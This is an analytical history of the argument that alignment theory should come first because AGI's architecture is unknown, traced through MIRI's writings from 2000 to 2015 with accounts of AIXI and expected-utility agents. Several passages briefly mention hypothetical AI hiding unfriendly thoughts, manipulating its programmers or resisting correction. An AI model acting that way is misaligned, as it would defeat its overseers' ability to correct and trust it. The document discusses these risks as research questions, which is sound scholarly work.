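# Paradigm-independence as a reason for theory-first AI alignment research

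## The argument and the words it needs

Paradigm-independence is one reason AI safety researchers have given for studying the theory of ideal reasoners ahead of the AI systems engineers can already build. The argument is that nobody knows what kind of machine the first artificial general intelligence will be, so researchers should work on theory that will be useful for any kind. Most of the people who gave this reason worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California. In 2015 MIRI described its mission as making sure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact, and for much of the 2010s it pursued that mission with mathematics rather than experiments. Since 2022 critics and defenders have disagreed about whether paradigm-independence guided that choice or was a justification added later.

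Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do most intellectual work at or above the human level. The exact threshold varies slightly between writers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets it at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Alignment is the technical problem of getting such a system to do what its makers intend. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) defines it to include designing, training, inspecting and testing highly capable systems, aimed at making them produce "all and only the outcomes their creators want". The word "only" matters because a capable system may achieve the intended result in a way that also causes great damage.

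MIRI mostly did not study neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. Engineers start with random weights, run the network on examples, measure the error, adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeat this very many times. Deep learning is this method applied to networks with many layers. The trained network may work very well, but what it has learned is stored in a large set of numbers that nobody wrote and that people find hard to interpret. In a logic-based program, by contrast, programmers write the facts and the rules of inference.

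An architecture is a design for an AI system, such as a trained network or a logic-based program. A paradigm is a family of architectures together with the methods for building them, and deep learning is the paradigm behind the leading systems of 2026. The choice of paradigm looked less settled at the start of the period. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) wrote that AI research had come in "waves and paradigms", and listed neural networks as one wave alongside logic, expert systems and probability.

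### Two idealized agents

An idealized agent is a mathematical model of a reasoner and decision-maker, often with unlimited computing power, which researchers study without building it. The simplest example is the expected-utility maximizer. It has a utility function $U$, which gives every outcome $o$ a number for how good it is, and a probability $P(o \mid a)$ for each outcome given each available act $a$. It picks the act with the highest average score:

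$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

If one act is certain to lead to an outcome worth 6, and another has a 70% chance of leading to one worth 10 and a 30% chance of leading to one worth 0, the second has an expected utility of 7, so the agent takes it.

A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s shows why this model covers more than it seems to. Suppose an agent can rank any two gambles and its rankings never run in a circle. Suppose also that whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is as good to it as B, and that mixing two gambles with the same third one never reverses their order. Then the agent's ranking of gambles matches a ranking by the expected value of some utility function. The theorem assumes nothing about hardware or code, but philosophers dispute its assumptions about preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's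 *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to the view that all rational preferences fit the theory: infinite or unbounded value, incomparable goods, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

Expected-utility theory leaves open where the probabilities come from. AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, fills that gap. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent that acts on an unknown environment in cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and gets back an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible up to a final cycle $m$. Its rule fits on one line:

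$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer (not the utility function of the earlier formula), and $q$ is any program that would produce the given observations and rewards in response to the given actions. Each such program is a hypothesis about the environment. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so ten extra bits make a hypothesis about a thousand times less likely at the outset. The sum excludes programs that conflict with what the agent has already observed. The square bracket holds the reward still to come, and the alternating maxima and sums cover every possible future, assuming the agent chooses the best action at each later step.

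No computer can carry this out. Hutter constructed a bounded version that considers only programs up to length $l$ and running time $t$, and its computation time grows as $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, $2^l$ already exceeds $10^{30}$. As Genewein and colleagues put it, no other agent does better than AIXI on average over all computable environments, with the simpler ones weighted more heavily. Other agents can still earn more reward in particular environments.

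Hutter justified studying a machine that nobody can build by arguing that unlimited computing power does not make AI trivial. It makes perfect chess trivial, because anyone can state what perfect chess is, but not driving a car or surviving in the wild, where stating the problem is part of the difficulty. On this view, a problem that remains after one assumes away all limits on computation reflects a gap in understanding rather than a shortage of hardware. AIXI has such gaps. It is uncomputable but considers only computable hypotheses, so it cannot represent itself as part of the world it acts on, and its calculations leave out damage to its own machinery.

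MIRI's theoretical agenda grew around gaps like that one. MIRI has called the agenda "agent foundations" since 2016, and its largest part is called highly reliable agent design (HRAD). HRAD covers how an agent can model a world that contains it, how it should choose when its choice has odd logical connections to other events (decision theory), how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has neither proved nor refuted (logical uncertainty), and how it can reason about successors smarter than itself.

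An idealized agent can still carry assumptions about design. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, point out that AIXI and all other established optimal agents of its type build an explicit model of their environment and use it to choose actions, whereas most practical reinforcement learning (training by reward) has the system learn directly which actions lead to reward. A quarter of a century after AIXI, they present what they describe as the first agent of the second kind with a comparable optimality proof. The claim that a theory holds for any architecture therefore needs to be checked for each piece of theory, even when the theory assumes unlimited computing power.

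### The premises

MIRI put versions of the argument into a research agenda in 2014 and an essay in 2015. Laid out in steps, it is this:

1. Nobody knows what architecture AGI will have.
2. Some problems arise for any sufficiently capable system, whatever its architecture.
3. Theory of idealized agents can make progress on those problems now.
4. Safety work tied to one architecture loses its value if the builders of AGI drop that architecture.
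5. So theory should come first.

The conclusion compares two uses of the same scarce effort, and none of the premises contains a quantity. Some arithmetic shows what is missing. Let $p$ be the probability that AGI will have the architecture which a given piece of safety work assumes, $v$ the value of that work if it does, and $c$ the share of the value that survives if it does not. Let $t$ now stand for the expected value of spending the effort on theory instead. Theory is the better choice when

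$$t > v\,\big[\,p + (1-p)\,c\,\big]$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $c = 0$, theory needs to be worth only a little more than a fifth of $v$. If half of the specific work would carry over to another architecture ($c = 0.5$), the threshold rises to 0.6 of $v$. If $p$ is also 0.8, it rises to 0.9. These numbers are illustrative, but people who accept every premise as written can still disagree about $p$, $c$ and $t$. Premise 1 is compatible with almost any $p$ short of certainty. A researcher in 2014 could honestly say that nobody knew the architecture of AGI and still give neural networks better than even odds. Premise 4 is much stronger if it means that specific work loses *all* its value under another architecture. And $t$ already accounts for the chance that the theorists don't get far and the chance that the people who build AGI have no use for their results.

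The word "first" also adds a claim about timing. If the architecture of AGI becomes clear many years before AGI arrives, work specific to that architecture can wait, and researchers lose little by working on theory in the meantime. If the architecture becomes clear only shortly before AGI arrives, waiting is dangerous, because the specific work has to start before anyone is sure that it is the right work. The premises do not establish which of these to expect.

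### Two claims and two other rationales

Premises 2 and 3 together give the generality claim, that theory of idealized agents will be useful whatever architecture AGI has. Premise 4 gives the obsolescence claim, that safety work tied to present neural networks will lose its value if someone builds AGI another way. Unlike the generality claim, which is a reason in favour of theory, the obsolescence claim is only a reason against theory's competitor. People tend to assert the two together. In a typical example, a reader commented on MIRI's 2015 essay that the Turing machine will last for centuries while a Pascal programmer may already be out of work.

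How AGI is built affects the usefulness of both the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and a tool that reads the internals of one particular network, for instance by finding which of its units respond to faces. If AGI turns out to be a logic-based program, the tool has nothing to read, as the obsolescence claim predicts. The theorem is still true, and it is also useful if the program has explicit preferences that satisfy the axioms. If AGI is instead a much larger network of the same kind, the tool, or a descendant of it, is what the engineers need. The theorem is still true but may not be useful, because a trained network need not satisfy the axioms and nobody can look inside it and find its utility function.

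A theorem can therefore hold for every architecture without being useful for every architecture, and the generality claim needs it to be useful. Genewein and colleagues write that practical algorithms have been hard to derive from AIXI, perhaps just as thermodynamics does not immediately give anyone a recipe for a combustion engine, and they concede that this body of theory is not the main driver of modern AI. Their remark is about building capable systems, and theory might serve safety better than it has served engineering. Still, it shows that the step from "true of all of them" to "helpful with whichever one we get" needs a separate argument. The obsolescence claim also has a gap. There are many levels of generality between "this one network" and "AI in general", and a method for testing explanations of one network's behaviour might survive a change of architecture that makes the tool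 itself worthless.

Two further reasons for theory often appear beside these claims, and neither depends on ignorance about architecture. One is the design rationale, which holds that people need theory to build a new, understandable AGI that they can align. Someone who holds this view thinks an opaque trained network is the wrong thing to build and wants theory as the basis for something better. In the 2015 essay, Nate Soares promised results that would be useful regardless of architecture, and also expected that any highly reliable system would need at least some components built from the ground up for safety and transparency. These two ideas are compatible, but they support different research. Under the design rationale, a theory is a complete success if it fits one safe machine that people can build, even if it doesn't help with any other.

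The deconfusion rationale is that the basic concepts (agent, goal, what would have happened had the agent acted differently) are unclear, and that researchers must clarify them before engineering can begin. MIRI's staff have compared engineering without this clarity to planning a trip to the Moon without calculus or Newtonian physics. Rice and Manheim stress that this rationale does not require an exact theory; becoming much less confused may be enough.

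Suppose a perfectly reliable source had told MIRI in 2014 that AGI would be a large neural network. This would affect each of the four differently. The generality claim would be unaffected. The obsolescence claim would still be true as a conditional, but it would no longer be a reason against working on large neural networks. The deconfusion rationale would be just as strong, since one can know the architecture and still be confused about agency. The design rationale would be undermined unless the theorists treated the predicted outcome as something to prevent, because the news implies that nobody will build the transparent alternative in time.

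Rice and Manheim sharpen one of these contrasts. If $P(x)$ means "we can understand and predict satisfactorily how the AI system $x$ will act", then a theory for building a safe agent from the ground up has to deliver $\exists x\,P(x)$, at least one such system. A theory for analysing whatever system someone else builds has to deliver $\forall x\,P(x)$, which is far more demanding. The generality claim is weaker than that second standard, because under it theory would help with every architecture but not fully predict each one. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for HRAD on the ground that it would reach the second standard, although the independent researcher John Wentworth had.

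Rice and Manheim's survey sorts the case for HRAD into four arguments: that it has some incidental use, that it reduces confusion, that it permits the exact specification of an agent, and that it permits prediction of arbitrary agents. The argument from an unknown architecture is not among them, which is slight evidence that it was not prominent in the debate by then. The evidence is only slight because they were asking *how* HRAD would reduce risk, and paradigm-independence is mainly a reason to prefer theory over a rival approach.

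### Telling a working reason from a rationalization

A rationalization is a reason that people give for a choice they made on other grounds. Whether a reason is sincere doesn't determine whether it is sound, so the two need separate evidence. The most obvious test of sincerity is whether anyone wrote the reason down at the time. Recollections of 2014 written a decade later are weak evidence, because by then everyone knew how neural networks had developed. A document from the time is better evidence, but a fundraising essay shows what an organisation was willing to tell its donors, which may not be the reason it acted on.

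It also matters whether this reason influenced the choice of projects. If researchers chose projects for their usefulness across architectures, we would expect to find them setting aside problems that mattered for only one kind of system, or favoring the mathematical problems most likely to carry over to trained networks. If the staff's mathematical tastes would have led to the same projects anyway, the reason explains little.

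An organisation's hiring, spending, and choice of which outside work to praise or ignore are also evidence of what it believed. People who thought that every architecture was still open would not act as though they had excluded one. A modest programme on neural networks would be consistent with the argument, as a hedge, and the complete absence of one would need explaining.

The last test is whether the reason changed when the evidence did. Premise 1 describes a state of ignorance, which new evidence can reduce. As deep learning succeeded in one field after another, $p$ rose for neural networks, and anyone who relied on premise 1 should have moved some effort towards them or explained why not. But a researcher who relied only on the generality claim had no need to respond to a rising $p$, unless the same evidence also showed that the theory did not fit trained networks.

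Whether the argument was sound depends on the odds a well-informed person could have given at the time. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues wrote that the likely architecture of human-level AGI was "more concrete than ever (but not certain)". Nobody had that evidence in 2014, so the argument is not less sound for lacking it.

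## To 2012: a plan to build safe AI, and doubts about neural networks

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a name it kept until January 2013. They meant to build an AGI. From 2000 to 2006, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute gave its mission on its tax returns as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". This plan bears on the premise that nobody knows what architecture AGI will have, because people who expect to build the first AGI themselves can choose its design instead of having to guess at someone else's.

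### A seed AI by 2010

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which predates the institute by seven months, proposed creating a smarter-than-human intelligence by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to exist before nanotechnology, which he thought was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He planned to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gains each time. Volunteers would write the core architecture as open-source software, companies would use it to make programming cheaper, and the resulting industry would supply labour and computing power. The AI would keep improving itself until it could "decide what to do next".

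Yudkowsky denied that a mind could come from "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", or from a few principles and a lot of knowledge. He thought earlier researchers had believed this because their computers were too weak for anything else. In his view, a seed AI would need much original design, and the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that had produced novel results in game-playing and circuit design. The large neural networks of the 2020s are much closer to the approach he rejected than to the one he proposed.

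The institute's plans became more specific after it was founded. In a note added to the document, Yudkowsky said that much of it was obsolete. A private research team would now design the seed AI, because a better understanding of the problem might make this possible with fewer resources. He had set out that understanding in another paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He described the paper as a discussion of how to build a general intelligence in a short Foresight Institute notice, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*. In 2001 the institute also began work on Flare, a programming language for the project, but cancelled it in 2003.

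### Friendly AI as a design problem

Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The institute still intended to build one, but now had to work out how to make it safe. Yudkowsky's near-book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean AI systems that can make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them.

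Yudkowsky divided the task into three problems: content, or getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly; acquisition, or getting it to learn what is friendly; and structure, or building an AI that *wants* to learn this. He considered only the structural problem unique to the field. Programmers would certainly make mistakes, and an AI with the right structure would treat those mistakes as something to correct. The book was therefore mainly about the architecture of a goal system, and it took its background theory of AI from another of Yudkowsky's papers. The Foresight Institute's *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary* (2001) repeated his claim, made about an early version of the book, that nobody before him had proposed specific "design features and cognitive architectures" for a benevolent AI. A year later, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divided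 intelligence into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

One part of *Creating Friendly AI* resembles the later generality claim. Yudkowsky wrote that the engineer of a toll bridge should assume far more and far heavier traffic than the accountant does, and that a designer of Friendly AI should likewise prepare for the hardest case. He therefore required that Friendliness survive drastic changes in the AI's cognitive architecture. He even thought it fair to ask that the method work on unusual parallel chips prone to radiation errors, although he expected the first AI to run on ordinary hardware. He also claimed that "Any real-world AI will employ goal-oriented cognition", which is close to the premise that some problems arise for every capable system.

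But Yudkowsky was thinking of changes that a single AI would make to its own architecture. A method could keep working through every rewrite by an AI designed around it and still be useless for a machine that someone else had built differently. He also used the statement about goals to introduce the design of a goal system, not to argue that theory should come before some other kind of safety work.

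*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) turned to what such an AI should aim at. In it, Yudkowsky called "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence". This is more abstract than his language in 2000 and may show that he was thinking less about particular programs, though the remark is about terminology.

An encyclopedia entry headed *Yudkowsky* (2005), which a blog reposted that November, gives the institute's goal as developing a theory of Friendly AI and "implementing that theory as a software system". The reason it gives is that the outcome depends heavily on the structure of the first AI to exceed human-level intelligence. A group that believed this and wanted a good outcome would have reason to design that structure itself. The entry is an outsider's summary and weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the institute's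 own documents.

The wording of the mission became less direct over time. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the 2007 version as "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". By 2010 the institute wanted to develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI and to foster a research community. Between those dates, it backed an attempt to build AI. OpenCog, an open-source project on cognitive architectures, began in 2008 under Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research from 2007, and had eleven interns that summer. OpenCog is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed, because Goertzel had his own ideas about AI, but it shows that the institute was willing to support one particular architecture.

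The plan to build an AI remained after these changes. In a video that went online in 2011, Yudkowsky described his job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building it. A commenter cited the video under Wei Dai's post *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), which argues that the plan was bad even given what people knew at the time. Wei Dai had objected as early as 2004, when he suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring ways to enhance human intelligence. Another participant in the 2025 discussion, who had spent about ten years around MIRI's researchers, doubted that building an AI had been the main plan. He remembered efforts to make technical progress, create a public research field and improve the judgement of important decision-makers. But he got to know MIRI only after most of this period, and the mission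 statements and the video are direct evidence for the earlier years.

### What Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks

Critics of neural networks in these years could hold at least three different views: that the networks would not lead to AGI, that they might but would be unsafe, or only that their enthusiasts argued badly. Yudkowsky's writings contain some of each, and people who quote them often conflate the three.

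*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) includes neural networks in a table that sorts assumptions by whether they make the designer's task easier or harder. Yudkowsky put "self-opaque neural nets" on the easier side, because an AI that cannot read its own workings cannot rewrite its goals or resist when programmers change them. But he put thinking that is opaque to *humans* on the harder side, because the AI could probably hide unfriendly thoughts.

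The best-known passage comes from "The Outside the Box Box", a 2007 blog post in which Yudkowsky complained that people who try to think unconventionally tend to reach for the same stock idea. His example from AI was the outsider who announces that logic has failed and that the answer is neural networks, which work just like the brain. He wrote that people had been saying this for three decades and there was "Still no general intelligence." Most of the passage is a criticism of how people argue, but in the last remark he also counts the lack of results against neural networks themselves.

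In other posts of the period he attacked the analogy with the brain. A network may be massively parallel and interconnected, as a brain is, but two things that share one property need not share another. He asked why people compared networks with a human brain rather than an earthworm's. He thought that networks trained by backpropagation (the standard way to work out how each weight should change) resembled biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He suggested that brains may perform well because of the selection pressure that shaped them, not because they are made of neurons. The consistent tone of these posts suggests that he didn't expect neural networks to succeed, though someone could accept all of these arguments and still expect them to succeed for some other reason.

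In the post where he described himself as "no fan of neurons", Yudkowsky did write enthusiastically about one neural network, which had about twenty neurons and controlled a robot. Its builders had copied it from biology in close detail, with a name and an equation for each neuron, and they knew how the whole network worked. He objected to building a network without understanding it.

"Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008) states his safety objection most clearly. He granted that neural networks and evolutionary programming (in which random variation and selection produce the code) had grown more powerful over decades of slow improvement. But networks were opaque and hard to make transparent, and evolved code might do things besides what its makers asked for. Friendly AI as he conceived it had to improve itself repeatedly while keeping exactly the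 same goal, and he thought the strongest existing techniques were incompatible with that in basic ways. He feared that the field would end up with mature, public techniques that could produce an unfriendly AI but not a friendly one, unless researchers redid thirty years of work.

This is an argument for starting on theory early. He warned that engineers cannot invent Friendliness when they need it and bolt it onto a finished design. But the argument comes from his beliefs about known techniques. If everyone were certain that AGI would be a neural network, the argument would be just as strong and the nightmare more likely.

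Readers have since disagreed about how much Yudkowsky got wrong. His critics argue that someone who expected neural networks to work would not have written these posts. They say he believed AGI would come only from an architecture its makers understood, whether a faithful imitation of the brain or something crafted by hand, and that even the twenty-neuron robot fits that belief. His defenders reply that he never denied that networks *could* work. They say he objected mainly on safety grounds and was wrong about timing, as almost everyone was. Some add that he was right about the networks of 2007, which could not have led to AGI as they stood. One of them still conceded that the posts count against his judgement of which research would work, though not necessarily of which research could be made safe.

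The texts give little support to another suggestion, that Yudkowsky might have kept quiet about the promise of neural networks to avoid encouraging dangerous research. If that had worried him, he could have avoided the subject, but he kept returning to it.

The 2008 paper supports the defenders on safety, and the blog posts support the critics on his expectations. The two are compatible, since one person can think a method both unpromising and unsafe. Someone who thinks networks will not lead to AGI puts $p$, the probability that AGI will be a neural network, close to zero. Someone who thinks they will, but that nobody can make them safe, puts $v$, the value of safety work on them, close to zero. Either belief makes theory look like a better choice than work on networks, and neither depends on being unsure which architecture AGI will use. Saying that the enthusiasts argue badly does not determine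 $p$ or $v$.

### How neural networks looked in 2008

Low expectations of neural networks were normal. The obvious argument in their favour was that the human brain is a network and is generally intelligent, so some network can be, but people had no sign that such a machine was near. In 2008 even Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the field's most enthusiastic promoters, could point to little better than wins in contests to recognise handwritten digits. Convolutional networks, a type suited to images, had done well on a handful of tasks, but the large successes were still four or five years away.

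There were early signs of what neural networks could do. In a 2007 lecture at Google, Geoffrey Hinton described a network whose layers narrowed to a few dozen units and then widened again. He trained it to reproduce each picture of a handwritten character as its output, so the narrow middle layer had to hold a compressed description of the picture. This step needed no labels, so the network could learn from a very large number of pictures. A small ordinary network then learned from labelled examples to identify the character from the compressed description. The task was modest, but the method found structure in the data that nobody had specified beforehand.

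Shane Legg was the clearest exception to the general pessimism. He expected neural networks to take off and reach human level in the mid-2020s. He based about half of his case on projections of computing power and the other half on recent discoveries in neuroscience, which he believed had finally shown how the brain works. His forecast has held up better than his reasons for it, since much of the neuroscience-inspired research that followed has been abandoned. Wei Dai recounts that Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that Yudkowsky introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel before Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reasoned from computing power much earlier. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected machines to equal humans in about forty years, or around 2028.

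The institute's critics could be just as sceptical about learning machines. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed the institute by telephone and email with Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who had helped to fund it (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky granted that a program could teach itself a game such as chess by trial and error, because programmers can simulate the game perfectly. He found it hard to imagine the same for general intelligence, which seemed to require a perfect simulation of the whole world. He added that most useful superhuman programs had been closer to "written by humans" than to "written by themselves". He expected that the makers of AGI would first have to understand and formalise what intelligence is. He and the institute agreed on this, although he doubted the value of its research.

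Despite these doubts, the chance that neural networks would succeed was not negligible. Yudkowsky knew a serious researcher who was betting on them, and anyone could have argued for them from the example of the brain. A cautious forecaster in 2008 could have given them a modest probability of success within a few decades, while admitting that the systems of the time were unimpressive.

### An objection from 2011

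The argument from paradigm-independence is hard to find in the institute's own planning documents. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an introductory paper from around 2010, declines to forecast when human-level AI will arrive, but does not use this uncertainty about timing to argue for theory. In the original version, the Singularity Institute said its main approach was to promote AI whose benevolent motives stay stable under self-improvement, partly because it thought a treaty to restrict AI would be hard to enforce. The Singularity Institute's 2011 strategic plan does treat the route to AGI as an open question. It proposes "detailed models of pathways to intelligence explosion", meaning a runaway of self-improvement, but lists this as part of estimating the risk, separately from solving problems in Friendly AI theory. None of these documents argues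 that theory should come first because the pathway is unknown, though Yudkowsky wrote a great deal in these years and may have made that argument elsewhere.

The telephone call of May 2011 is a better test, because the objection came up directly. Karnofsky told Tallinn that making safety tools so early seemed like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use, and that new ways of thinking about intelligence might make the institute's work irrelevant before AGI existed. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and asked whether insights from a company such as Google might have the same effect. They were applying the obsolescence claim to theory, because they suspected that the institute's research was itself tied to one picture of AI.

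Tallinn accepted that neuroscientists or AGI start-ups could produce something that made the work moot. He argued that even work that might turn out irrelevant was worth doing, because he put the chance of death from an AGI disaster in double digits. He did not make the generality claim, though it would have been the natural reply. When Karnofsky pointed out that the research assumed a computer rewriting its own source code, Tallinn agreed that it did not cover every kind of sudden takeoff. For instance, human scientists copied into computers might quickly develop an AGI.

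Karnofsky then described a program that only predicts the results of different actions and reports them, much as Google Maps reports a route. Somebody might use such a program to take control of the world. Tallinn conceded that research on Friendliness would probably not help much at that point, but said it could prevent the situation "by increasing the probability of an FAI [Friendly AI] being constructed first". This is an almost pure example of the design rationale, in which the purpose of the theory is to build one safe machine before anyone builds a dangerous one.

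Tallinn was a donor, not a member of the research staff, and he said he knew only part of the institute's output, so the staff may have had a better answer despite his silence. But his account fits the research. He described "reflectively consistent decision theory", one of the institute's projects, as a tool for the case where a system can inspect and rewrite its own code. An AI that modifies itself needs a way to reason about its successor and ensure that the successor keeps its goals. Problems of this kind led to the mathematics MIRI took up next, starting with a week-long workshop on logic, probability and reflection in November 2012.

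The design rationale therefore explains most of what the institute planned and wrote before 2013, including its stated mission, its attention to goal systems and self-modification, and its rejection of neural networks as material for a safe AI. The generality claim explains very little of it. Yudkowsky believed that some facts about goals hold for any capable AI, and others could later build the generality claim on that belief, but in these years he used it to design a particular kind of machine. By the time MIRI began to defend its theory as useful whatever architecture AGI might have, it had already started its research programme for a different reason.

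## 2013–2015: the argument as MIRI stated it

MIRI's researchers were publishing mathematics on self-modifying agents in 2013, well before MIRI explained in detail how it chose its problems. That explanation came in December 2014, in Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein's research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The agenda begins with three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals its programmers give it, specifying good goals formally, and getting the agent to cooperate while programmers correct the mistakes in its first version. It describes six research topics, four of which make up highly reliable agent design, and gives reasons for choosing them. Some of this research was already under way, so the reasons partly describe choices MIRI had made earlier.

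A topic had to meet four criteria. It had to be tractable, with concrete open problems on which researchers could make progress immediately. It had to be uncrowded. Soares and Fallenstein called program verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) absolutely crucial, but left it out because an active community already worked on it. It had to be focused, so that progress would specifically help people build aligned systems, not just intelligent ones. Finally, it had to be something that people could not safely delegate to early smarter-than-human machines. Computer vision fails this test because a capable machine would have its own reasons to improve its vision. Removing a machine's incentive to manipulate its programmers passes, because people could not trust a machine with that incentive to find a way of removing it.

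None of the four criteria requires that a problem arise for every architecture. A problem that matters only for machines that reason by formal proof could meet all four. The explanation of tractability comes closest to the generality claim. Without working designs for smarter-than-human systems, the two researchers thought it "difficult if not impossible" to begin aligning real ones. They would therefore study the problems faced by "an intelligent system embedded within reality", which would help whether such systems arrived in ten years or in a hundred. This makes the theory independent of the date of AGI and suggests that it is independent of design too, but they did not state the latter explicitly.

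A short section of the agenda deals with the possibility that the work will turn out to be irrelevant. Soares and Fallenstein answered that anyone who works in advance runs this risk, and that starting now was wiser than trying to produce all the theory at the last minute. Like Tallinn in 2011, they accepted the risk and did not argue that the theory would be useful for any architecture, though this was an obvious place to do so. They compared early theory only with late theory and not with safety work on the AI systems of 2014, presumably because they did not think such work would count as a start on aligning smarter-than-human systems.

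The agenda includes a good argument that theory can be general. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that formally understanding a system means knowing precisely what problem it should solve and why this particular system will solve it. Researchers can work on the first part at any time, but they can't work on the second until someone builds the system. A statement of the problem also need not mention the machine, just as the definition of checkmate is the same whether a person or a computer is playing.

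But they wanted the equivalent of game trees and backtracking, not only of a definition of checkmate. A game tree has a branch for each legal move, then a branch for each reply, and so on until every possible game ends. Backtracking starts from the finished games and works backwards, counting a position as won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent. These ideas define perfect play, but they are also the beginning of a method, and a method may suit some kinds of machine better than others.

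### Dating the phrases

The agenda exists in two versions, and only the later one contains the phrase that best expresses the generality claim. MIRI announced the agenda on 23 December 2014 in a post titled *Our new technical research agenda overview*. In a 2016 update to that post, MIRI retitled the agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* to distinguish it from a second agenda on machine learning. In the retitled version, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) no longer refer to an intelligent system embedded within reality, and instead aim to understand the problems faced by "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system". The 2014 in the citation is the year of the original report, so it does not date this phrase. The revised bibliography still lists a paper for a 2015 conference as forthcoming, so they may have changed the text early in 2015, or nobody may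 have updated the references.

The web page on which MIRI presented the agenda is also hard to date. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* explains that it concentrates on theory because "little is known about the design or implementation details" of smarter-than-human systems. This is the plainest statement of the argument's first premise, and it leads directly to the conclusion. The page describes a bibliography of research as of January 2015, which suggests an early date. But the same sentence contains the phrase "agent foundations", which became MIRI's name for the agenda in 2016. The sentence was in print by 2017, when the agenda came out as a book chapter.

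In March 2015, Soares made a related argument in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, a guest post for the Future of Life Institute (Soares, 2015). He wrote that researchers had no concrete designs for human-level AI to test, so research on his chosen problems "must be theoretical and exploratory". (The institute introduced the post as the work of Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, but put Soares's name on it.) Soares argued here that theory was needed because the design was unknown, but he did not promise that the theory would fit whatever design appeared.

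| Wording | Where | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "an intelligent system embedded within reality" | Soares and Fallenstein, original agenda | December 2014, or shortly after |
| "must be theoretical and exploratory" | Soares, guest post | March 2015 |
| "regardless of their architecture" | MIRI, essay by Soares | July 2015 |
| "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" | Soares and Fallenstein, revised agenda | between early 2015 and 2017 |
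| "little is known about the design" | MIRI, web page | between January 2015 and 2017 |

Most of the other changes to the agenda weakened its claims. In the extract that MIRI posted on the day of release, a solid theoretical understanding is "necessary" for confidence that a system is aligned, but in the revised text, found in the surviving PDF under the original title, it is only "important". The original says "the theory" must come first in safety-critical work, while the revision says only that "certain theoretical insights" must. Progress on the agenda would make aligned systems "drastically" easier to design in the first version and "markedly" easier in the second. Soares and Fallenstein became more cautious about how much theory people need, but expected it to apply to a wider range of systems. Quoting the revised wording as MIRI's position in 2014 therefore makes the early agenda look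 more deliberately neutral about architecture than it was.

### The essay of July 2015

In July 2015 MIRI published Soares's essay *MIRI's Approach* as part of a summer fundraiser. Soares wrote that MIRI's research team, which had three people, found its problems by asking which ones would remain unsolved "even if the challenge were far simpler". The researchers might ask, for instance, what they still could not do if they had enormous computing power and only wanted the machine to pursue a very simple goal.

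The problems then had to be tractable and uncrowded, as the agenda required, and they had to be ones that people could not safely leave to a machine. Soares thought these filters were usually uncontroversial. The controversial claim, he wrote, was that asking the question identifies problems whose solutions will help people design safer AI software "regardless of their architecture". He spent the rest of the essay defending this claim, and near the end he repeated that the missing insights would be useful "no matter what architecture early intelligent machines take on". The generality claim was therefore explicit by the summer of 2015.

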